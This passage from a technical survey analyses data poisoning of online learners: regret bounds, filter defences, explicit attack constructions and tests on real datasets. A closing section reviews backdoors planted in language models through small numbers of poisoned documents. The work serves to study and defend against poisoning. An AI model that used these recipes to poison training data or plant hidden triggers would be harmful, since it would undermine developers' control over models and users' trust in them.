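When little is known about the noise in clean batches, the threshold must grow like $\sqrt{T}$ to avoid rejecting them. An attack just below the threshold can therefore be of order $\sqrt{T}$, but each batch has a weight of only about $1/T$ in the final model. $K$ such attacks shift the model by about $K/\sqrt{T}$, giving a squared error of about $K^2/T$. This error vanishes only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. If large noise values are very rare, a lower threshold is enough, and the error vanishes for any $K$ that grows more slowly than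 $T$.

The theorem assumes that every batch follows the same linear rule, that the attacker changes only the labels, and that the batches are informative about every weight. In image classification experiments, Hu and Duan poisoned 10 of 100 batches, and a simpler version of the test detected all the attacks. Here $K^2/T$ is 1, so the theorem guarantees little for a run of 100 batches.

The last row of the table covers attacks that add noise whose average is zero given everything the attacker knows. Such noise averages out over time, though an attacker can slow learning by aiming it at the weights about which the data provide the least information. Hu and Duan defend against this by choosing the penalty to protect those weights. But reporting spam as valid always pushes the labels in the same direction, so a spammer who does this to a fixed share of batches falls in the first row, where the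 error need not vanish.

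## Do defended online learners behave as the bounds say?

A regret bound covers every possible attack, while an experiment measures only the damage from the attacks tried. If the measured error is far below the bound, either the bound is loose or a stronger attack exists. Wang and colleagues provide the most material for comparing bounds with experiments, since they report both for OGD defended by several filters. Their learner uses the logistic loss and has no limit on its weights.

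### A norm limit does not protect the final model

Suppose a filter admits every example of length at most $R$, and a semi-online attacker wants the final model to be close to a target $v$. After the clean stream, the attacker adds fakes labelled $+1$ with $x=\gamma(v-w)$, where $w$ is the current model. A step on the logistic loss adds a positive multiple of $yx$ to the model, so each fake moves it straight towards $v$. The new model $w'$ satisfies

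$$\|w'-v\|\le\left(1-\frac{\eta\gamma}{1+e^{\gamma\|v\|^2}}\right)\|w-v\|.$$

The attacker keeps $\gamma$ fixed, so the fakes get shorter as the model approaches the target, and each one removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. The number of fakes needed therefore grows only logarithmically with the required precision.

For example, suppose $\eta=0.05$, $R=1$, the trained weights have length 1 and the target is their negative, so the initial distance is 2. The norm limit allows $\gamma=0.5$. By the inequality, 316 fakes bring the model within 0.1 of the target and 559 bring it within 0.01.

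Wang and colleagues call this the easy regime, meaning easy for the attacker. When $R$ is small, the number of fakes needed is roughly proportional to $1/(\eta R)$, so a smaller $R$ slows the attack but never prevents it. A smaller $R$ also makes the filter reject more genuine examples. These results are consistent with the bounds on clean regret, which do not limit the error of the last model.

### Filters that can block a target

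A fake $(x,-1)$ changes the model exactly as $(-x,+1)$ does, so only the vector $yx$ matters. Every update adds a positive multiple of some admissible $yx$. In the hard regime, all of these vectors lie in a convex set that contains no point in the direction from the initial model to the target, so no number of fakes can produce the target. If the admissible vectors instead include every short vector in the direction of the target, the attack above works quickly.

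A labelling oracle is a defence that can fall in either regime. The attacker chooses $x$, but a person or a program supplies the label. Suppose the labels always agree with a linear rule $u$. Then $y\langle u,x\rangle$ is positive for every example, and each update increases $\langle u,w\rangle$. If the learner starts at zero, the attacker can therefore never produce the model $-u$.

The sphere and slab filters can also stop an attacker from reaching a target. In the earlier example, the class centres were at $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$, clean data makes the first weight positive, and the attacker wants it negative. A sphere filter with radius 3 admits fake positive examples between the origin and $(-1,0)$, so the attack succeeds. The attack is impossible with a radius of 2 or less, because no admissible positive example has a negative first coordinate. The slab filter with threshold 4 admits only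 positive examples whose first coordinate is between 1 and 3, and negative ones between $-3$ and $-1$, so every update raises the first weight.

The hard regime rules out a particular target, but not all harm. The slab leaves the second coordinate free, up to the norm limit. Suppose the clean stream ends with weights $(1,0)$, the step size is 0.05 and the norm limit is 6. About 120 fake positives at $(1,5)$ would raise the second weight to about 0.78, and the filter would then misclassify a genuine positive example at $(2,-3)$. (This is a direct calculation, not a published result.)

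Between the two regimes, longer fakes can be less effective. Wang and colleagues give an example with a single weight of 0.5, a target of 1 and a step size of 1. One fake with $x\approx1.63$ reaches the target exactly. If the attacker can only use fakes with $x=10$, at least 8 are needed, and with $x=20$, at least 551. The model already classifies these fakes correctly with a high score, so their logistic gradients are tiny. If only $x=2.5$ is allowed, one fake overshoots the target, taking the weight to about 1.06, and adding more cannot bring it back.

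Both centre-based filters need an initialisation set that the attacker can't tamper with. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests of five other defences that rely on trusted examples, in which performance collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. A class centre should be less sensitive to poisoning, because if 1% of the averaged examples are fake, they move the centre by at most 1% of their average distance from the clean centre.

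### Two streams with 10% poison

Slow steering matters less to a fully online attacker, who wants errors throughout the stream. Wang and colleagues prove that the same norm limit can be adequate on one stream and nearly useless on another. On both streams, the learner starts at zero with a step size of 1, the filter admits examples with norm at most 1, and the attacker adds one fake example for every ten clean ones.

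In the one-feature stream, $x$ is 1 or $-1$ and the label is its sign, so the learner is right whenever its weight is positive. A fake can lower a non-negative weight to $-0.5$ at worst, and the next clean example makes it positive again. If several fakes arrive together, it takes at most as many clean examples to undo them. The attacker therefore causes at most one clean error per fake, or errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. (The very first prediction can add one more, because the weight starts at zero.)

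In the 10,000-feature stream, each clean example has a single non-zero feature, equal to 1 or $-1$, and the label is again its sign. The correct model has only positive weights. Each clean example gives information about only one weight, but a fake can affect many at once. The attacker picks 1,000 weights that are not negative and sends an example labelled $+1$ with $-1/\sqrt{1000}$ in each of those positions.

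The proof follows the sum of all the weights:

1. Each such fake lowers the sum by at least $\sqrt{1000}/2\approx15.8$, while a clean example raises it by at most 0.52.
2. The attacker never lowers a weight that is already negative, so no weight falls below $-1/\sqrt{1000}$ and the sum never falls below about $-316$.
3. Over a million clean examples, the attacker has 100,000 opportunities to send a fake. If 1,000 non-negative weights were available in more than 40,000 of them, the sum would fall below $-100{,}000$, which is impossible.
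4. In at least 60,000 cases, then, fewer than a tenth of the weights are non-negative. The ten clean examples before each of these opportunities each have a chance of more than 90% of being misclassified.

With probability above 0.99, the learner misclassifies at least half of the first million clean examples. The true fraction is probably higher, because by a rough calculation the attack keeps the number of non-negative weights near 1,000, which would mean errors on about 90% of the clean examples.

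### The regret bound on the same streams

Wang and colleagues don't compute regret bounds for these streams. The table gives them for a slightly different learner, projected OGD on the hinge loss, so the comparison with their error rates is only approximate. The poison term is $kDG$ divided by the number of clean examples, with $G=1$.

| | One feature | 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Proven clean error rate (logistic loss, no projection) | at most 10% | at least 50% |
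| Length of a comparator with no hinge loss | 1 | 100 |
| Diameter $D$ | 2 | 200 |
| Poison term per clean example | 0.2 | 20 |

A comparator needs a weight of at least 1 on every feature to have zero hinge loss. With 10,000 features, the shortest such comparator has length $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$. The resulting poison term of 20 is uninformative, because a model with all its weights at zero has a hinge loss of only 1 per example. Without poison, the bound after a million examples would be 0.2.

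Restricting the weights to a smaller set would not bring the bound below 1. If the weights have length at most $B$, the best comparator has a loss of $1-B/100$ and the poison term is $0.2B$, so the two sum to at least 1 for any $B$. On a million clean examples, the bound guarantees an average loss below 1 only if the attacker adds fewer than about 4,000 fakes, or 0.4% of the number of clean examples.

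That limit is not very pessimistic. Consider a fake labelled $+1$ with $-0.01$ in every position. Under the hinge loss it lowers the sum of the weights by $100\eta$, and a clean example raises the sum by at most $\eta$. One fake before every 100 clean examples is therefore enough to keep the average weight at about zero or below. The clean loss then averages about 1 or more, no better than an untrained model. So the bound stops being informative at 0.4% poison, and a simple attack makes learning useless at 1%. (These too are direct calculations.)

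A spam filter with a large vocabulary resembles the 10,000-feature stream. A genuine email provides information about only the few words it contains, while one of Nelson and colleagues' dictionary emails affects the weight of every word in the filter's vocabulary. The regret bound reflects this difference through $D$, which must be large for the comparator to classify short emails with confidence.

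### Experiments on four datasets

Wang and colleagues tested the norm limit, the sphere filter and the slab filter, applying the norm limit alongside the other two. They left out the labelling oracle because they had no suitable labelling functions. The datasets were medical records of breast tumours, images of the digits 1 and 7, images of bags and sandals, and IMDB film reviews.

| Dataset | Features | Training examples | Fakes added to steer the final model | Stream length, fully online test |
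|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 9 | 400 | 80 | 400 |
| MNIST 1 v 7 | 784 | 8,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| FashionMNIST | 784 | 8,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| IMDB | 100 | 10,000 | 200 | 1,000 |

In the semi-online test, the attacker aimed for the exact opposite of the model that the clean stream produced, and the fake examples came at the end. The experiment tested each filter at ten thresholds, which admitted from 10% to 100% of the clean examples.

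The results broadly matched the theory. The norm limit was always in the easy regime. The slab filter had the widest hard regime, which extended to thresholds that kept 70% to 80% of the clean examples. With strict thresholds, some attacks failed even in the predicted easy regime, because the experiment fixed the number of fakes, while the theory allows any number. When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.05 or 0.01 to 1, which reduces the number of fakes needed, these attacks succeeded, but those in the hard regime still failed. An attack designed for offline learners was ineffective throughout.

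In the fully online test, a random 10% of the positions in the stream were poisoned. The slab filter gave the lowest error on all four datasets, and the norm limit gave the highest. The sphere filter had lower error than the norm limit on every dataset except IMDB. With 20% poisoned, the slab filter still kept errors low, and the sphere filter typically kept the error rate below 20%.

Breast Cancer was the hardest dataset to attack and IMDB the easiest. Against the weaker defences on IMDB, the attacker caused more errors on clean reviews than there were fake reviews. With 100 fake and 900 clean reviews, that is an error rate above 11%. The number of features does not explain the ranking, since IMDB had 100 features and the image datasets had 784. Wang and colleagues suggest that the images were easier to learn because they are centred and similar in size.

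The regret bound is too weak to predict these error rates. With $T=1{,}000$ and $k=100$, it limits the average excess loss on clean examples to about $0.15DG$. For that to be below 1, some linear model must separate the classes and keep every clean example at a distance from its boundary of at least 29% of the length of the longest example. This margin is 100% in the one-feature stream and 1% in the 10,000-feature stream. Film reviews are unlikely to reach 29%.

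The attacks in the fully online test were not the strongest possible either, so the measured errors are lower limits on the worst-case error. At each poisoned position, the attacker ran a semi-online attack from the current model towards a fixed bad target, because existing attacks designed for the whole stream were too slow or needed to know future data.

### The cost of discarding clean examples

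Online error was usually lowest when the threshold kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Stricter filters slowed learning too much, and looser ones let the attacker move the model quickly. At the extreme, a norm limit below 1 in the 10,000-feature stream rejects every clean example, so the model learns only from the attacker's examples.

The regret bound and the experiments lead to different conclusions about filtering. The learner still incurs loss on a genuine example that the filter discards, so discarding one can add up to $DG$ to clean regret, as much as letting a fake through. Suppose a filter removes all 100 fakes in a stream of 1,000 along with 20% of the 900 clean examples. The bound then includes 180 discarded clean examples instead of 100 fakes, and rises from about $132DG$ to about $210DG$. On this calculation the learner would be better off with no filter, but in the experiments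 a slab filter that discarded a similar share was the best defence.

The bound is higher because it allows for discarded examples that are unlike all the others. In these datasets, a model that learns from typical images of a 7 can presumably also recognise many of the unusual ones that the filter discards. This may not be true of a spam classifier if every long newsletter is discarded from its training data. Its average error rate could be low even if it misclassified most newsletters.

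Unlike the top-k filter, the slab filter has no limit on how many clean examples it can discard, but it can reject fakes of ordinary length.

### Timing and learning rates

Wang and Chaudhuri's earlier paper tested attacks on streams of 400 examples, with every feature kept between $-1$ and 1. The data were synthetic two-dimensional clusters, two image datasets reduced to 50 features, and the Spambase emails.

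Attacks that took the order of the stream into account did more damage than offline attacks or attacks that only flipped labels, except on the two-dimensional data, where no attack was very effective. The final model was easier to damage than the learner's performance over the whole stream.

The best positions for the altered examples depended on the learning rate. With constant steps, or steps proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, attacks on the final model concentrated on the end of the stream, while attacks on overall performance started early so the damage lasted longer. With steps proportional to $1/t$, the best positions were at the start for both goals, and the attacks did the most damage.

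The vulnerability in this last result may come from the small initial step and not from the $1/(\mu t)$ schedule, which gives logarithmic regret on curved losses. Wang and Chaudhuri's steps were only a tenth of $1/(\mu t)$ on three of the datasets and a fifth on Spambase. With a tenth, the first step is 0.25 and the 400th is 0.0006. The penalty on large weights gradually shrinks the effect of early examples, but far too slowly to make up for this difference. A gradient at the start of the stream can therefore move the final model more than a hundred times as far as an equal gradient at the end. With steps of exactly $1/(\mu t)$, the shrinkage offsets the larger early steps, and every gradient has the same influence on the final model.

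Wang and Chaudhuri recommended, but did not test, methods in which no model depends heavily on a few examples, such as averaging the models from the second half of the stream so far.

### Other tests of defended learners

A learner can also use its own predictions to filter its data. *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, 2019) tested this on a logistic classifier for handwritten digits. The learner skips an example if the current model gives its label a probability below 10%. Without a defence, an attack with 10% poisoned data raised the error in telling sixes from nines from 12% to 25%. The rule removed this effect completely and did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack.

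The rule is equivalent to skipping every example with a logistic loss above 2.3, so it has the same weakness as LEARN when the model is wrong. Collinge and colleagues apply it only once the model is fairly stable, and warn that a strict threshold would stop the model from adapting to real changes. They did not design their attack to get past the rule.

Their other defence combines a fast learner, with a step size of 0.1, and a slow one, with a step size of 0.0001. The combination gives more weight to whichever does better on 200 clean validation examples. Before an attack with 17% poison, the fast learner had 92% of the weight. Its share fell to 8% during the attack and recovered afterwards. This limits the damage from a short attack, but the slow learner would eventually follow a persistent one too.

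Most of the more recent tests use non-convex models, to which the regret bounds do not directly apply. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) studied a malware detector that retrains on newly collected files. At a poisoning rate of 2.85%, malicious files falsely labelled "benign" lowered the share of malware it caught from 94.7% to 86.0%. However, the false alarm rate also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%, and the detector's ability to rank files by risk hardly changed. Much of the damage may therefore come from a shift in the detection threshold.

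The defence admits a file only if three separate models agree on it. It removed 95.6% of the poisoned files and kept 84.5% of the clean ones. But the 95.6% applies to heavily modified files. These did less damage than lightly modified ones, and the detector still caught 93.1% of malware despite them. The experiment also covered only one round of poisoning.

Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested five learners that are based on decision trees and update continuously on network traffic from internet-connected devices. The defence, adversarial training, applies the attack to each training batch and adds the result to the batch. The table gives accuracy without and with the defence when the attacker flips different shares of the labels.

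| Learner | No labels flipped | 40% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 94% → 6% | 94% → 6% | 6% → 6% |
| Leveraging Bagging | 90% → 43% | 19% → 30% | 6% → 54% |
| Streaming Random Patches | 94% → 11% | 29% → 15% | 6% → 91% |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 94% → 94% | 94% → 6% | 6% → 70% |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 94% → 12% | 84% → 8% | 6% → 6% |

At 40%, the defence helped only one of the five learners, and without an attack it badly damaged four of them. A likely reason is that flipping the labels of a clean batch adds false labels, while flipping those of a fully poisoned batch restores the true ones. The high accuracies are also less impressive because about 94% of the examples belong to one class. The Hoeffding Tree's precision figures match those of a classifier that gives every example the same label.

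*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in offline regression, where some defences left the model worse than an unprotected one.

For OGD itself, the test by Bose and colleagues is still the closest comparison between a proven limit and measured damage. The loss under attack stayed below their certificate. The ordinary regret bound would have been of little use there. The penalties they considered allow weights at a distance of at least 17 from zero, so $D$ is at least 33. With 5% poison, the poison term alone would then be about 1.75 per clean example, even with $G=1$, while a model that has learned nothing has a hinge loss of 1.

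## Do these bounds say anything about neural networks?

The regret bounds for OGD do not apply to neural networks, because a network's loss is not a convex function of its weights. Of the four steps in the OGD proof, only the comparison of each loss with its tangent uses convexity. The other three bound the sum of $\langle g_t,w_t-u\rangle$ by $DG\sqrt T$ for any sequence of gradients. Without convexity, that sum can be small while the learner's loss is far above the comparator's.

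Suppose the one-word filter gives a message containing "prize" the score $\max(0,w)$ instead of $w$. This function is called a ReLU, and most neural networks contain many of them. All the genuine messages are valid, and the weight starts at 0.99. An attacker sends 50 messages falsely labelled "spam", which lower the weight to $-0.01$ at a step size of 0.02. The score is now 0, and small changes to the weight don't affect it, so every later gradient is zero and the weight stays at $-0.01$. The filter has a loss of 1 on each of the next 9,950 genuine messages, while $u=1$ has no loss. Clean regret is therefore 9,950, whereas the bound for convex losses would be 300. With the ordinary score $w$, the filter would recover within 51 messages, and its clean regret would be about 26.

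A real network has many units and is unlikely to lose them all this way. But the example rules out a general bound of order $DG(\sqrt T+k)$ for OGD on non-convex losses, because a short attack can do permanent damage.

### From regret to a near-stationary point

Regret can still help to analyse non-convex training if the online learner chooses the updates instead of the model. Cutkosky, Mehta and Orabona (2023), in *Optimal Stochastic Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization through Online-to-Non-convex Conversion*, use this idea to minimise a fixed function $F$, such as a network's expected loss. Each round has three steps:

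1. The learner picks an update $\Delta_t$ of length at most $r$, and the model moves from $x_{t-1}$ to $x_t=x_{t-1}+\Delta_t$.
2. The algorithm computes a noisy gradient $g_t$ at a random point on the line between the two models. The expected value of $\langle g_t,\Delta_t\rangle$ is then exactly the expected change in $F$.
3. The learner receives the loss $\langle g_t,\Delta\rangle$. This is linear in the update, and therefore convex, whatever the shape of $F$.

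The learner's total loss is, in expectation, the total change in $F$. If $F$ starts at most $A$ above its minimum, this loss can't be below $-A$. Now divide the $T$ rounds into blocks of $m$, and compare the learner in each block with the update of length $r$ that points directly against the block's average gradient. If these average gradients were large, the comparator would have a loss far below $-A$, and the learner's regret would be high. Low regret therefore forces the average gradients to be small. For OGD restarted at every block, the average of their norms is at most

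$$\frac{A}{rT}+\frac{2G}{\sqrt m}.$$

Half of the second term comes from regret and half from random noise. The points in each block lie within $\delta=rm$ of their average, so the average is near-stationary, meaning that the gradients around it nearly cancel. With $A=G=1$, $\delta=0.1$ and $T=10{,}000$, the bound is smallest, at 0.3, with blocks of 100 rounds and updates of length at most 0.001. After a million rounds, the smallest bound is 0.065. Cutkosky and colleagues prove that no algorithm using only gradients can improve on this rate in general.

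Later work extended the conversion to heavy-tailed noise (*Online Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, 2025) and to models restricted to a convex set (*Optimal Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Constraints*, 2026).

### The conversion with poisoned gradients

Cutkosky and colleagues assume that each gradient is correct on average, which is not true of poisoned gradients. But we can add the poison separately, as with altered examples in a convex problem. Suppose an attacker replaces $k$ gradients and can't foresee later genuine examples, and no gradient, true or false, is longer than $G$. Two updates differ by at most $2r$, so each replacement adds at most $2G\times2r=4Gr$ to the regret on the true gradients. Dividing the total by $rT$ adds

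$$\frac{4Gk}{T}$$

to the bound. (This is a direct calculation, not a published result.) In the example with 10,000 rounds, 100 false gradients raise the bound from 0.3 to 0.34, and 1,000 raise it to 0.7. Once a quarter of the gradients are false, the bound is uninformative.

The poison term again depends on $k/T$ and does not require a limit on the network's weights. Zhang and Cutkosky needed special penalties because their learner's weights could grow exponentially, but here the learner only picks updates of limited length.

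However, a near-stationary model can still perform badly. The ReLU filter stuck at $-0.01$ has a gradient of exactly zero but a loss of 1 on every genuine message. The conversion limits how far poisoned data can keep training from settling, but it does not limit the loss of the model once training settles.

### Early guarantees for two-layer networks

Guarantees on the error itself require stronger assumptions. *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang, Mianjy and Arora, 2021) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained by stochastic gradient descent. In a wide enough network, each weight moves so little during training that the output is almost a linear function of the weights. The logistic loss is then nearly convex, so a version of the regret argument applies again.

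They also assume that a very wide network's initial features separate the clean classes by a margin $\gamma$. The table gives their results for inputs with $d$ features, leaving out constants and logarithms. The error is the average over all the models from training.

| Attack | Limit on the attack | Error on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Changes inputs, keeps labels | Total change $\gamma^2\sqrt n$ | $1/(\gamma^2\sqrt n)$ |
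| Changes every input slightly | Each change $1/\sqrt{hd}$ | $1/(\gamma^2n)$ |
| Flips labels at random | About $\sqrt n$ flips | $1/(\gamma^2\sqrt n)$ |

The limit of about $\sqrt n$ flips resembles the convex case, where poison starts to dominate the bound at $k=\sqrt T$. But the width must be at least of order $1/\gamma^8$, which is 100 million units for a margin of 0.1. The width also can't be too large, because a changed input can affect the loss more in a wider network. In image experiments, accuracy on clean test data rose steadily with width when the training data were clean, but rose, levelled off and then fell when they were poisoned. Wang, Mianjy and Arora did not prove that excessive width causes this fall.

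*Guarantees on Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks Under a Data Poisoning Attack* (Karmakar, Mukherjee and Muthukumar, 2020) studies networks that need not be very wide. Each network predicts a number, and all its hidden units share one set of trainable weights. The paper assumes that the true responses come from a network of the same form, that the inputs are symmetric around zero, and that the attacker can change a response by at most $\theta$. The algorithm resembles gradient descent but leaves out the slope of the ReLU, so a unit whose output is zero can still learn.

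The bound on the distance between the learned and true weights is proportional to $\theta$ and doesn't shrink with more data. For a single ReLU with 100 standard normal inputs, the theorem applies only if the attacker changes fewer than about 10% of the responses. If the attacker changes 5%, the learned weights are within about $4.5\theta$ of the true ones with 95% probability. As in the convex case, some lasting error is unavoidable if the attacker can change every response.

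### Backdoors in language models

Recent findings on backdoors in language models appear to conflict with bounds that depend on $k/T$. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

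The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour. In *SilentCall* (2026), which studies backdoors in AI agents, no fine-tuning run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when these made up 49% of the data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), 2,500 to 50,000 poisoned documents produced a backdoor that worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training, but found that further training on clean data can weaken some backdoors.

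Adding clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 poisoned examples linking a user's name to answers in German, though no example contained German. After this training, the model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned examples alone had no such effect.

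They found the same pattern in a small handwritten-digit classifier, where the trigger was a white patch. Clean examples raised its rate of triggered errors from 10% to 60%, while at most 0.3% of the same digits without the patch were misclassified this way. The language model results come from two small models, so the effect may differ in larger ones.

### A backdoor in a convex learner

Neither finding refutes a regret bound. The bounds don't apply to these networks, but similar effects occur in convex learners, where the bounds do apply. Suppose a spam filter has one weight for "prize", between $-1$ and 1, and another for a marker that never appears in genuine mail, between $-2$ and 2. Every genuine message is spam containing "prize". The filter runs OGD on the hinge loss with a step size of 0.02, and genuine messages have already brought its weights to $(-1,0)$.

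The attacker now sends 100 messages that contain both "prize" and the marker, falsely labelled "valid", with genuine messages between them. Each fake raises both weights by 0.02. On the next genuine message, the learner incurs a loss of 0.02 and moves the weight for "prize" back to $-1$, but does not change the marker's weight. After 100 fakes the weights are $(-1,2)$, so spam containing the marker has a score of 1 and passes as valid. The attack has added only 2 to the clean regret, however many genuine messages there are.

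The filters $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,2)$ have the same loss on every genuine message, so no measure based only on that loss can distinguish them. If the step size is fixed, the number of fakes doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove a similar result for linear classifiers trained offline. If the clean data leave some directions unused, a fixed number of poisoned examples can plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the clean dataset.

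The two-word filter also shows how clean data can activate poison. Trained only on the fakes, OGD starting from zero would stop at weights of $(0.5,0.5)$, because nothing in the data separates the effect of "prize" from that of the marker. The genuine messages hold the weight of "prize" at $-1$, so the marker's weight has to rise to 2 to fit the fakes. Clarke and colleagues propose a similar explanation based on regression with a penalty on large weights, which is also a convex problem, but their model doesn't explain why very large amounts of poison sometimes work without clean data.

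### Regret as a security measure

A small $k/T$ therefore limits the average harm to clean examples, but not the harm to inputs that an attacker chooses. The limit can be useful against an attacker who wants to make a filter worse for everyone, but it gives little protection against one who wants a few particular messages to get through. *Robust Learning Under Clean-Label Attack* shows that even correctly labelled poison can leave many individual test examples open to attack, including for some learners whose ordinary error is as low as possible.

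Accuracy on clean data is a poor test for backdoors. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a simple classifier and finds that when a share $\pi$ of the training data is poisoned, the backdoor changes clean accuracy only by an amount of order $\pi^2$. The paper also finds that if $\pi$ falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times as strong to work on a linear classifier, but only about 3 times as strong to work on one that learns its own features. Theory that treats a wide network as nearly linear may therefore underestimate the risk.

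Limiting the weights can help. If the two-word filter's weight vector were limited to length at most 1, $(-1,0)$ would be the only choice with no loss on genuine mail, and it would also catch marked spam. Manoj and Blum prove more generally that if the trigger is smaller than the margin between the clean classes, a classifier with suitably limited weights can't fit both the clean data and a large enough set of fakes. The remaining training loss is a sign that something is wrong.

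A regret bound also limits the damage if the filter keeps learning while the attacker uses the backdoor. When users correctly label marked spam, those messages are clean rounds, and their losses count towards clean regret. The two-word filter would misclassify about 50 of them before its score for marked spam fell to zero. A language model whose training has ended is not corrected this way. Its developer has to search for triggers directly, and testing suspicious data separately is not enough, because the poison may have no effect until it is mixed with clean examples.
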